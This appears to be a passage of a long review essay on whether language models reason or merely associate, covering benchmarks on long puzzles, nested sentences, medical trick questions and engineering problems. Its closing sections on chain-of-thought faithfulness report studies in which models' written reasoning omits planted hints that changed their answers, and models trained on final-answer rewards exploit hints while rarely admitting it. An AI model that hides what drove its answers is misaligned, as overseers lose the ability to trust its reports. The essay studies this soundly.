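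The strict score is the right one for deciding where to use a model. It is less useful for deciding whether the model reasons, because people who understand arithmetic also make slips, and few of them would answer 544 questions four times without one. Occasional wrong answers are compatible with reasoning, but errors that recur whenever a problem mentions inflation or a discount are much harder to reconcile with it.

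### Templates that pass the test

A model could also pass all of these tests without reasoning in any demanding sense. As in the reactor example, new numbers rule out a memorised answer but not a learned template, and the same is true of new names or an emotional tone. A changed rule is a harder test until the model has seen enough examples to learn a template for that rule too.

A model that answers by matching problems to stored templates would need many more templates when several changes are combined. If a problem can vary in five independent ways, with four possibilities for each, there are $4^5 = 1024$ kinds of problem. The model would need a template for each kind, whereas a model that dealt with each kind of change separately would need only about 20 pieces. A tester therefore learns more from combinations that are probably absent from the model's training data, such as a stirred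 tank with a bypass, quantities in base 9 and a remark about the tank's colour, than from changing only the numbers another thousand times.

The model may have learned the 20 pieces as patterns that it puts together as needed, as a defender of the template explanation could argue. But to put them together correctly, it has to choose each piece to suit the problem and use the result of one in the next.

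## On which kinds of question does answering by association fail?

Long problems are an obvious way to test the limits of association, because even a model that feeds each result into the next step has more chances to go wrong. So are questions whose familiar wording points to the wrong answer, and questions that give too little information to settle on any answer. People find all of these hard too, so a low score means little without an estimate of how a careful solver would have done.

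### Many dependent steps

Suppose a problem takes $k$ steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a solver gets each step right with probability $p$. If slips are independent and the solver never catches one, the chance of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right}) = p^k.$$

With $p = 0.98$, the solver gets every step right 82% of the time over ten steps, 36% over fifty and 13% over a hundred. To reach 90% over fifty steps, it would have to get 99.8% of single steps right.

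This rule applies equally to a person doing a long calculation by hand, though critics of language models sometimes present it as proof that the models must fail. It also assumes that nobody checks the work. If the solver corrects a share $c$ of its slips, its success rate per step rises from $p$ to $1-(1-p)(1-c)$. Correcting nine slips in ten raises a rate of 0.98 to 0.998, and the chance of getting through fifty steps from 36% to 90%.

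So the sign of association would be where and how suddenly a score falls as length increases, not the fall itself. There are 8.1 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers for multiplication, and no training text contains more than a small fraction of them. A model that relied on familiar pieces of calculation should do well on sizes it had often seen and very badly just beyond them.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) looked for this pattern in the GPT models of the time, using long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and problems that involve picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems.

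A score of 59% doesn't rule out that the model used the right method. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes about twenty small operations, so a solver that used the right method and got 97.4% of the operations right would also score 59%. Dziri and colleagues also found that wrong products were often partly right, especially in the first and last digits. In 347 × 682 = 236,654, the final 4 follows from 7 × 2 alone, and the size of the two numbers roughly indicates the leading digit. A model could learn both links without multiplying, but a pupil who multiplied properly and made a mistake in the middle would also get those digits right.

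Dziri and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence. They trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications of limited size. It became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. A pupil who can multiply three-digit numbers almost without error will manage most four-digit ones, because the method is the same and there are only about twice as many operations. GPT-3 had evidently learned something narrower than this method, and they found that its successes depended partly on having seen the same partial calculations in training. They also spent $90,000 continuing the training long after GPT-3 had mastered the familiar sizes, to see whether a general method would emerge late, but none did.

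They concluded that writing out the steps could not solve the problem, because a model that produces one word after another cannot take the whole into account. Later work has undermined this conclusion. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and a formal proof fails if a single step is wrong. Proof checkers also report which step failed, so a model that works with one can correct nearly all its mistakes.

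### Towers and river crossings

The best-known experiment on long problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple critique of reasoning models that caused much argument that year. It tested the models on four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The other puzzles were Blocks World and a game of swapping checkers. A simulator checked every move.

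Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how well reasoning models handle complexity.

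Lawsen (2025) replied within the month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection, that the models had got zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles, was plainly right. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat held only three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

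Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of space, or stopped early because they expected to run out. One model's Hanoi solution broke off with a remark about keeping the list from getting too long. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, and the main models could write 64,000 tokens. The last column of the table applies the $p^k$ formula to a solver that gets 99.9% of moves right.

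| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, where the list of moves fills a small fraction of the space available for output. That space runs out only at 13 disks, and the revised paper leaves out everything above 12. The models also made errors rather than simply stopping early. With eight disks, they typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255.

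The models became less reliable at each move as the puzzle grew, so slips at a constant rate don't explain the failure either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every five-disk puzzle, so it must have got about 99.9% of those moves right. At that rate it should have solved most eight-disk puzzles, and a first mistake around move 40 would be unusual.

Claude often got through more than 100 moves of the ten-disk puzzle but went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks. Yet the shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the last peg, which takes the same moves as the ten-disk puzzle. Claude was therefore getting moves wrong that it could get right with ten disks, which is hard to explain if it was following a rule. Perhaps it was imitating how a long solution looks instead of working out each move. It may also have reasoned less, since the models wrote less reasoning about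 the largest puzzles.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all of the few attempts worked. This shows that the models had learned the method, but it is weak evidence of reasoning. The program is a few lines long and appears in many programming textbooks, so the models could have written it by association alone. Shojaee and colleagues had found that putting the method in the prompt didn't help, which makes sense if the models had already learned it but had trouble carrying it out.

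Claude could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but went wrong around move 4 of the 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has fewer examples of River Crossing. That may be true of the larger versions, but the version with three pairs is a medieval riddle, usually told about jealous husbands. If Claude knew the riddle, changing the characters to actors and agents was enough to keep Claude from recognizing it. River Crossing also takes more thought per move than the tower, where a simple rule determines each move, so a person might find it harder too.

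### Who chased whom

Understanding a sentence can also take many dependent steps. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", the dog chased and the cat meowed. Each further clause nested this way adds a noun and a verb, and the verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns, so the reader has to remember every noun until its verb appears. Writers almost never nest clauses more than two or three deep, so models can't have seen many deeper examples.

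Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 such sentences with up to six levels. Half describe likely events. The rest pair verbs with unlikely nouns, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". Someone who knows only that airplanes taxi will say that the airplane taxied, but according to the grammar, the bicycle did.

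Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on likely and unlikely sentences at the first level. At the sixth, it correctly answered 80.9% of the easy questions ("What did the dog do?") about likely sentences but only 43.0% of those about unlikely ones. Claude seems to have relied more on what usually happens as the grammar got harder to follow. With thinking enabled, its scores at the sixth level were 94.6% and 91.9%.

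The hard questions were about causes and consequences. At the sixth level, thinking raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% on likely sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% on unlikely ones. These scores probably understate its understanding, because the official answers can be odd. One question is about the consequence of the dog's involvement in "The dog that the mailman startled barked". The official answer is "none", but a sensible reader might say that the dog barked.

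Thinking didn't remove the effect everywhere. On questions of medium difficulty at the sixth level, Claude scored about the same on both kinds of sentence without thinking, but with thinking it got 84.1% on the likely ones and 71.0% on the unlikely ones. Some chains of thought give the right number of animals or people in the sentence, then several lines of doubt and a wrong number. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the grammatical reading because another made more sense.

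The unlikely sentences also have more two-word verbs, such as "pedaled past" and "whistled at", which make consecutive verbs harder to separate. People might find this difficult too, but the human comparison is too small to tell. Three volunteers answered six questions about each of eight sentences, so each human score rests on 18 answers. Their accuracy on likely sentences fell from 83% at the first level to 39% at the third, then rose to 72% at the fourth, which is more likely to be noise than a real improvement.

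### A brain bleed without a brain

Long problems demand memory and care as well as reasoning. A short question with a misleading cue avoids this, because a solver who notices the decisive fact needs only a step or two to answer it.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 medical questions of this type. In one, a patient who takes anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, has become less alert. Doctors learn to suspect bleeding in the brain and order a head scan, but this patient has no brain. The right choice is to find out more about the patient, who may always have been like this. GPT-4o's answer cited the abnormal recording of brain activity and described a bleed as possible.

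Psychologists call this kind of mistake the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method comes to mind and keeps people from seeing a better one. In the 1940s, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the second jar, then pouring from it into the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several such problems, many people used the same method to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, although they only needed to fill the first jar and pour from it into the third once.

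Experience can make the effect worse, since an expert has more familiar methods to fall back on. Five physicians who took mARC-QA averaged 66%, and on 20 of the 100 questions at least three of them missed the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1, the best model Kim and colleagues tested, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. Some models specialised in medicine scored close to zero, but mostly because their answers were off topic, so those scores are weak evidence of rigid thinking.

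Newer models have caught up. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (2026), Shidara, Prem and colleagues gave the same questions to reasoning models from 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, and neither it nor Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from the physicians. But with only five physicians, only a large difference would have been significant, so the models may be somewhat better or worse. Kim and colleagues had already published the questions, so the newer models might have seen them in training.

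Shidara and colleagues go further and suggest that the best models are less prone to the effect than people, because the top five reliably answered between 55% and 70% of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. But this result shows only that models and physicians find different questions hard. The 20 questions were chosen because physicians missed them, so anyone who makes different mistakes will do better on them. Even DeepSeek-R1, which did worse than the physicians overall, beat them on these 20, by 51% to 36%.

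Because mARC-QA is made up of traps, a model that tended to reject obvious answers would do well on it but badly with ordinary patients, for whom the obvious answer is usually right. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information, and a general preference for that option might raise a model's score. Testing each trap alongside an ordinary case where the obvious answer is right would show whether a model can tell them apart.

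### The same patient with one finding changed

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 such pairs. Each consists of an ordinary case and an altered version in which the patient keeps most of the original symptoms, but the findings that distinguish one disease from another point to a different diagnosis. The main measure is how often a model that got the ordinary case right repeats that diagnosis for the altered one.

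GPT-5 did this 52% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%. That looks like a serious step back from the good results on mARC-QA. In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning made no use of the decisive findings. The diseases with the worst results included pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) and early HIV infection, which can look like more common complaints such as anxiety or flu.

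However, the ordinary cases were hard. Chen and colleagues chose cases where the correct diagnosis was almost tied with the runner-up, and GPT-5 got only 54% of them right. A model that couldn't distinguish the two diseases and guessed at random would get half of the ordinary cases right, and after a success it would repeat the original diagnosis half of the time. Those figures are close to GPT-5's, so guessing could explain its results without any old habits to overcome.

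After getting the ordinary case right, GPT-5 gave the new diagnosis in 29% of altered cases and some third diagnosis in 19%. When it chose between the original and new diagnoses, it stuck with the original almost two times in three, which is a little worse than the coin. That suggests some fixation, though much less than the headline figure of 52% implies.

Chen and colleagues screened the pairs with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, keeping a pair only if at least two of the three models judged that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. The same models often missed that diagnosis when they had to produce it themselves. They may have been able to recognise the diagnosis but not produce it, as the Einstellung effect would predict. Or they may have been too likely to accept a diagnosis that was suggested to them.

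Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%, so most of the altered cases are probably sound. But approving a diagnosis is easier than making one, so we can't tell whether 52% is bad without knowing how often doctors stick with the original diagnosis on the same cases.

### Trick questions about everyday life

Misleading cues also appear in questions outside medicine. SimpleBench is a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations that require only school knowledge. The familiar-looking part of a question often suggests a calculation that a reader who pictured the situation would rule out. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the set has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five attempts.

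When SimpleBench was new, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, about half the human baseline of 83.7%. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 76.4% on SimpleBench's leaderboard, and in June 2026 a newsletter by Doroshenko reported 81.9% for Claude Fable and 79.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on 8 September but marks the figure as unverified. The benchmark's makers have crossed out "Still Surpasses" in its subtitle, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models".

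The human baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all nine were equally good at such questions, the baseline would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so a model at 86.6% is about level with the average person. The instructions also help the models a little by telling them to pick the most realistic answer. Still, the 42-point gap between o1-preview and people has closed in about two years, and trick questions of this kind no longer separate the best models from ordinary people.

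### Before the test results arrive

Exam cases usually contain everything a solver needs, because someone wrote them to have an answer. A real patient may report only a headache. The doctor then has to think of several possible explanations, called a differential diagnosis, keep considering each one, and choose tests that will distinguish between them.

Association should be less useful when a question gives only part of a disease's description. The full description appears with the disease's name in thousands of texts, but half of it fits several diseases. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, and a symptom is three times as common in the first as in the second. If the patient has the symptom, the probability of the first disease is 75%. A model that always names the first disease will be right in three out of four such cases, which would be a good exam score. But if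 the model then disregards the second disease, it will miss every patient with the symptom who has that disease.

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, starting with age, sex and symptoms and later adding examination and laboratory results. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a statement by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Marc Succi, who led the work, calls differential diagnosis part of an "art of medicine" that AI can't yet replicate.

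The marking makes the second figure hard to interpret. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it was fully correct. If a complete list has five diagnoses and a model includes each independently with a probability of 70%, it will produce the whole list only $0.7^5$, or 17%, of the time. Its failure rate will be 83%, although it will usually name three or four of the five. A final diagnosis has only one item to get right. Part of the contrast between 90% and 20% therefore arises because longer answers have more items to miss, and only doctors' scores under the same rule could show how much of the contrast has another cause.

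Medical schools have a format that avoids this all-or-nothing marking, the script concordance test. The candidate reads a short case with a suspected diagnosis, learns one new fact and says how much it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced doctors answers as well. If $n_r$ of them gave the rating $r$, the candidate who gives the same rating earns

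$$\text{credit}(r) = \frac{n_r}{\max_j n_j}.$$

If nine panel members choose +1 and six choose +2, an answer of +1 earns a full mark and an answer of +2 earns two-thirds. The format is useful for testing reasoning because candidates must judge what a new fact adds to the case so far, and knowing which disease usually goes with a description isn't enough. However, it rewards agreement with the panel, so a model that judged the evidence better than most doctors would lose marks.

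The newest models scored best in Rao and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5 and Grok 4 reached 78% on a combined measure of all the stages, compared with 64% for the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, though this improvement was slower than on trick questions. The experiment also made one part of a doctor's job easier, because the models received the next batch of information whether or not they had asked for the right tests. A model working on its own could follow a wrong idea, order only tests that fit it and never receive the result that would have corrected it.

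The mARC-QA questions test whether a model can tell when it needs more information before answering, and newer models choose to seek it much more sensibly than o1 or GPT-4o did. But these questions list seeking more information among the options. A patient who describes a headache to a chatbot doesn't suggest that it ask another question, so the model has to do so unprompted.

### When the model lacks a fact

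Models also fail on questions about rare enzymes, obscure regulations or the side effects of a drug that few people take. These failures have little to do with whether a model associates or reasons, because reasoning usually can't supply a fact the solver has never come across, and a model that remembers the fact can answer without reasoning. A benchmark full of rare facts can therefore be very hard and still mostly measure memory.

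Kim and colleagues tried to separate missing knowledge from failure to use it by including only questions that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a new medical graduate. A tester can check more directly by asking about each fact separately, much as Wu and colleagues checked that GPT-4 could count in base 9. If a model correctly answers that a person without a brain can't have a brain bleed, but still orders the scan, it failed to use a fact it had. The same check works for whole benchmarks. If a model gets the facts needed for 80 of 100 questions right but answers only 40 of the questions correctly, missing knowledge can explain at most 20 of its 60 mistakes.

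It is not always clear whether a wrong answer comes from association or from reasoning with false knowledge. In another mARC-QA question, the blood pressure reading comes from a part of the body where it can't be measured properly. OpenAI's o1 answered that the pressure should be measured again on the forehead, with a special cuff that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure of common sense. If o1 had wrongly learned that such cuffs exist, its conclusion was reasonable. But it may have settled on measuring again because that is the familiar response, and then invented the cuff to justify it.

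## Do a model's written steps show how it reached its answer?

A reader who saw only o1's explanation could not tell whether o1 invented the forehead cuff to justify a decision it had already made. But a chain of thought can also help a model reach its answer. Almost all language models are transformers, a type of network, and a transformer that writes out steps can solve problems it could not solve in a single forward pass.

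### What writing adds

Each forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but every token the model writes can carry an intermediate result into the next pass. A model that writes 500 tokens before its answer gets 500 passes, and each can build on the ones before it.

Someone following instructions for rearranging five cards in a row can get through a list of any length by writing down the new order after each instruction. A transformer that has to answer in one pass can save time by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results until one instruction remains. This takes seven rounds for 128 instructions. Longer lists need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers in which to do them.

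Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the writing helps. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ stand for the yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve if it writes $t(n)$ tokens before answering, where $n$ is the length of the question. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n).$$

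The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token per step. The right side is the set of problems that the machine can solve with about $t(n)+\log n$ units of memory, and the transformer can't solve any problem outside this set. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the tokens add very little to what the transformer can solve. A number proportional to $n$ is enough to solve the card problem, which no transformer can solve in one pass for lists of every length, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

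These results concern idealised networks and questions of unlimited length. They don't show that training will find the right parameters, or that a model has to write anything down to solve a four-step exam problem.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers, most with four layers, on a version of the card problem. Networks that had learned to write the running order solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers deleted the written steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Networks trained without written steps solved short lists but failed on longer ones, and adding layers only changed the length at which they failed.

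He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500 and AIME problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format, because these models have learned to think before answering. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not lower accuracy, while shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. When giving its final answer, the model seems mostly to copy a result that the chain already contains. The order of the sentences could still have mattered while the model was writing them.

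So the written steps can be necessary for the answer, but they may still mislead a reader. He and colleagues point out that their theorems don't require the steps to be faithful or even readable.

### Valid steps and faithful steps

Written steps are valid if each one follows from the question and the steps before it, and faithful if they reflect what produced the answer. A model might recall the answer, 200 litres, from a textbook and then write out a correct balance for the stirred tank. Its steps would be valid but not faithful, because they played no part in producing the answer. Another model might multiply where it should divide and show this in its working, which would make its steps faithful but invalid.

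A reader can check validity from the text alone, and a program can do much of the checking if the steps are calculations. Faithfulness is harder to check because it depends on how the model would have answered if something had been different.

### Engineering problems with computed steps

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for checking the working in solutions to engineering problems, such as finding the volume of a stirred tank. The October 2026 version has 150 templates from chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a program that picks realistic values, writes the question, and computes the answer and every intermediate value. Three experts per branch checked the templates and solved an example of each by hand. Each expert caught all four errors that the researchers had planted in their branch. Eleven models then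 answered 15 questions generated from each template.

Some templates change the method as well as the numbers. One asks for the average time until a set of pumps fails. A set of three pumps in series fails when the first pump does, so the pumps' failure rates add up. A set of two identical pumps in parallel fails only when both pumps have failed. If each lasts 2,000 hours on average, the first failure comes after 1,000 hours on average and the surviving pump lasts another 2,000, a total of 3,000. A model that applied the series rule would answer 1,000. But the question contains the word "parallel", so a model could pick the right rule by association, as it could with the plug-flow reactor.

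| Model | Right final answers | Templates solved in all 15 versions | Intermediate values stated | Right answers with a flagged calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 86.7% | 92.2% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 83.3% | 91.2% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72.0% | 89.2% | 7.5% |
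| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 80.7% | 89.7% | 5.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 81.3% | 90.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 73.3% | 88.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 69.3% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 51.3% | 89.2% | 23.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31.3% | 81.2% | 14.7% |

(GLM-5.3 ran out of space on 99 of its 2,250 answers. It would come first if those didn't count.)

The best models score almost the same on final answers but differ much more in reliability. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are two points apart on final answers and 18 points apart on templates solved every time. No model failed all 15 versions of more than five templates, so each solved nearly every kind of problem at least once.

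In 58 of the templates, every version requires the same derivation. Models solved some versions and missed others in 7% to 59% of these templates, depending on the model. We would expect a model that lacked the method to fail every version, and a model that applied it perfectly would solve them all. The models therefore seem to have had a suitable method but applied it unreliably.

The wrong answers support this. Domain experts read 137 of them, from four models at their providers' default settings, and calculation slips were the most common cause for all four. Conceptual errors, such as a wrong formula or setup, were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones. gpt-oss-20b made the most conceptual errors, and of the three models tested with the equations supplied, it was the only one to improve clearly, by 6.8 points. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained about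 half of the correct intermediate values.

This is good evidence that the models usually set up the problems correctly. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model that chose its formula by keyword and then got the arithmetic wrong would make the same kind of error.

### What the checks miss

An automatic check recalculates each displayed calculation from the numbers the model printed. For instance, it flags $0.92979^{2/3} = 0.95300$ because the result should be 0.95263. An expert reviewed 189 of the flags and found that 171 were real errors. Qwen3-235B has the highest error rate per answer, partly because it displays about ten calculations per answer, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash displays about three. Per calculation, gpt-oss-20b appears to make errors more often than Qwen3-235B.

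Wrong calculations can precede right answers for two reasons. The error may be too small to matter after rounding, or the model may print a wrong number but continue with the right one, in which case the printed step did not produce the answer. Gull and colleagues don't report how often each happens, which matters for judging whether the written steps are faithful.

Milestone coverage, the measure of intermediate values, is easy to overrate. In most cases a program looks for each expected number anywhere in the solution, allowing a tolerance of 0.5% and a change of units. It doesn't check the number's label, its position or whether later steps use it. Another language model judges the values the program can't find. A solution that reaches the answer by a different valid method loses marks because it skips some of the expected values.

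A model could also state a false principle, get every number right and pass. The researchers tested this by planting 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. The automatic checks caught none of them, and four language models acting as judges recognised at most about a third. Claude Sonnet 5's first place on milestones therefore means that it showed more of the expected route, but its reasoning may not have been sounder.

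EngTrace also grades only the solution a model presents. Some models first write a longer chain of thought, which their providers return separately and EngTrace does not check. Such a model may have found the answer in a messier way before it wrote the derivation that EngTrace grades.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Formal logic allows stricter checks, because every step has to follow from a short list of rules. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on several kinds of task in a very simple proof language, which the prompt explained. In one task, each model judged 300 short proofs, half of them faulty. For full credit on a faulty proof, it had to identify the first error and its type. The last column of the table gives the share of right verdicts that did not earn full credit.

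| Model | Right verdict | Full credit | Right verdicts without full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | 3% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 55% |

GPT-4o's verdicts were no better than chance, and most of the right ones came with a wrong diagnosis. The best models nearly always found the actual error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that stronger models rely less on superficial patterns, but note that the gap between right verdicts and right diagnoses is small partly because these models are close to full marks. High scores can't fully explain the small gap, since a model with 97% right verdicts could still have misdiagnosed most of the faulty proofs. One limitation of the test is that a model gets full credit for accepting a correct proof without explaining why it is correct.

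Models' written solutions have improved a lot since early 2025. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a study by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When o1 gave the right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0%. Models have since won gold medals at the Olympiad, where judges mark the whole proof.

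Strong models still make odd mistakes when they write proofs themselves. On one very simple problem, GPT-5.2 applied a rule in the wrong direction, although the prompt explained the rule with examples. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often use a step in their own proofs that they reject when shown it on its own. A bad step in a proof therefore doesn't always mean the model can't recognise a good one.

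### The "mirage" experiment

Valid steps on familiar problems might only imitate worked solutions. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University. They call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" that fails outside the range of examples a model has learned from.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model from scratch on simple operations with letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and another rotates the letters of a word, so APPLE becomes EAPPL. The model did well on familiar cases but failed quickly when the rule, the word length or the format changed. After training on four-letter words, it would add letters to three-letter words or drop them from five-letter words to fit its usual pattern.

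Because the researchers trained the model themselves, they knew exactly what was in its training data, which outsiders rarely know about a frontier model. But using their own small model is also the main weakness of their argument, because it was trained only on four-letter words and nothing in that data showed that length was irrelevant. Frontier models learn from text with words of every length and many kinds of code. When Golikov and colleagues scrambled contest problems according to rules that the prompt explained, GPT-5.4's score fell by only about 3% on average. GPT-5.4 may have seen similar scrambling in training, but it clearly wasn't restricted to one format, as Zhao and colleagues' model was.

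They also give an example from Gemini, a commercial model, which was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. It wrote that 1776 is divisible by 4 and is not a century year, so it is a leap year. It then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. The Decoder's reporter found that GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no trouble with the question. Still, the steps in the example were valid and the final answer can't have followed from them, and a count of right answers wouldn't reveal this.

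### Planted hints

Most contradictions between steps and answers are less obvious, so researchers create situations in which they know part of what influenced the answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the cues.

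Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Faithfulness in this test is

$$F = \frac{\text{changed answers whose chain acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}.$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

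Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The models acknowledged hints about consistency with an earlier answer least often, in 35.5% of cases.

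These percentages are inexact. When Young compared three ways of classifying the same cases, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. A model may also switch to the hinted option for a reason other than the hint, in which case a faithful chain would not include the hint as an influence.

A simple keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. A short final answer leaves out most of what is in the chain, so this gap is not enough evidence for Young's suggestion that models recognise the hint and systematically suppress it. Even so, a user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

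*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2025 paper, raises the more basic objection that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a senior doctor suggests a blood clot in the lungs, and a junior doctor looks again at the patient, finds three signs of a clot and writes them down. If the junior would have made a different diagnosis without those signs, the notes are faithful to part of the process, even though they leave out the senior doctor's suggestion. A chain could also mention a hint that had no effect, so checking for the hint can make a chain look either less or more faithful than it is.

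Hints also test faithfulness where it is most likely to fail. A model can copy a hinted answer without needing its written steps, but it does need them to solve a long card problem. The low rates show that written steps can omit what decided an answer, but these rates may not apply equally to long calculations.

More training doesn't necessarily fix the omissions. Young reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning based on final answers made chains only modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. When such training led models to exploit hints more often, their chains mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't depend on whether the model explains where that answer came from.

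### Errors inserted into the steps

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by changing them. Suppose that in the bypass problem, a model has correctly calculated that the tank needs a conversion of 8/9. A tester changes this to 7/8 and lets the model finish. If the final answer is 315 litres, which follows from 7/8, the model used the written value. If it is 360, the model either corrected the error or got the answer from somewhere else.

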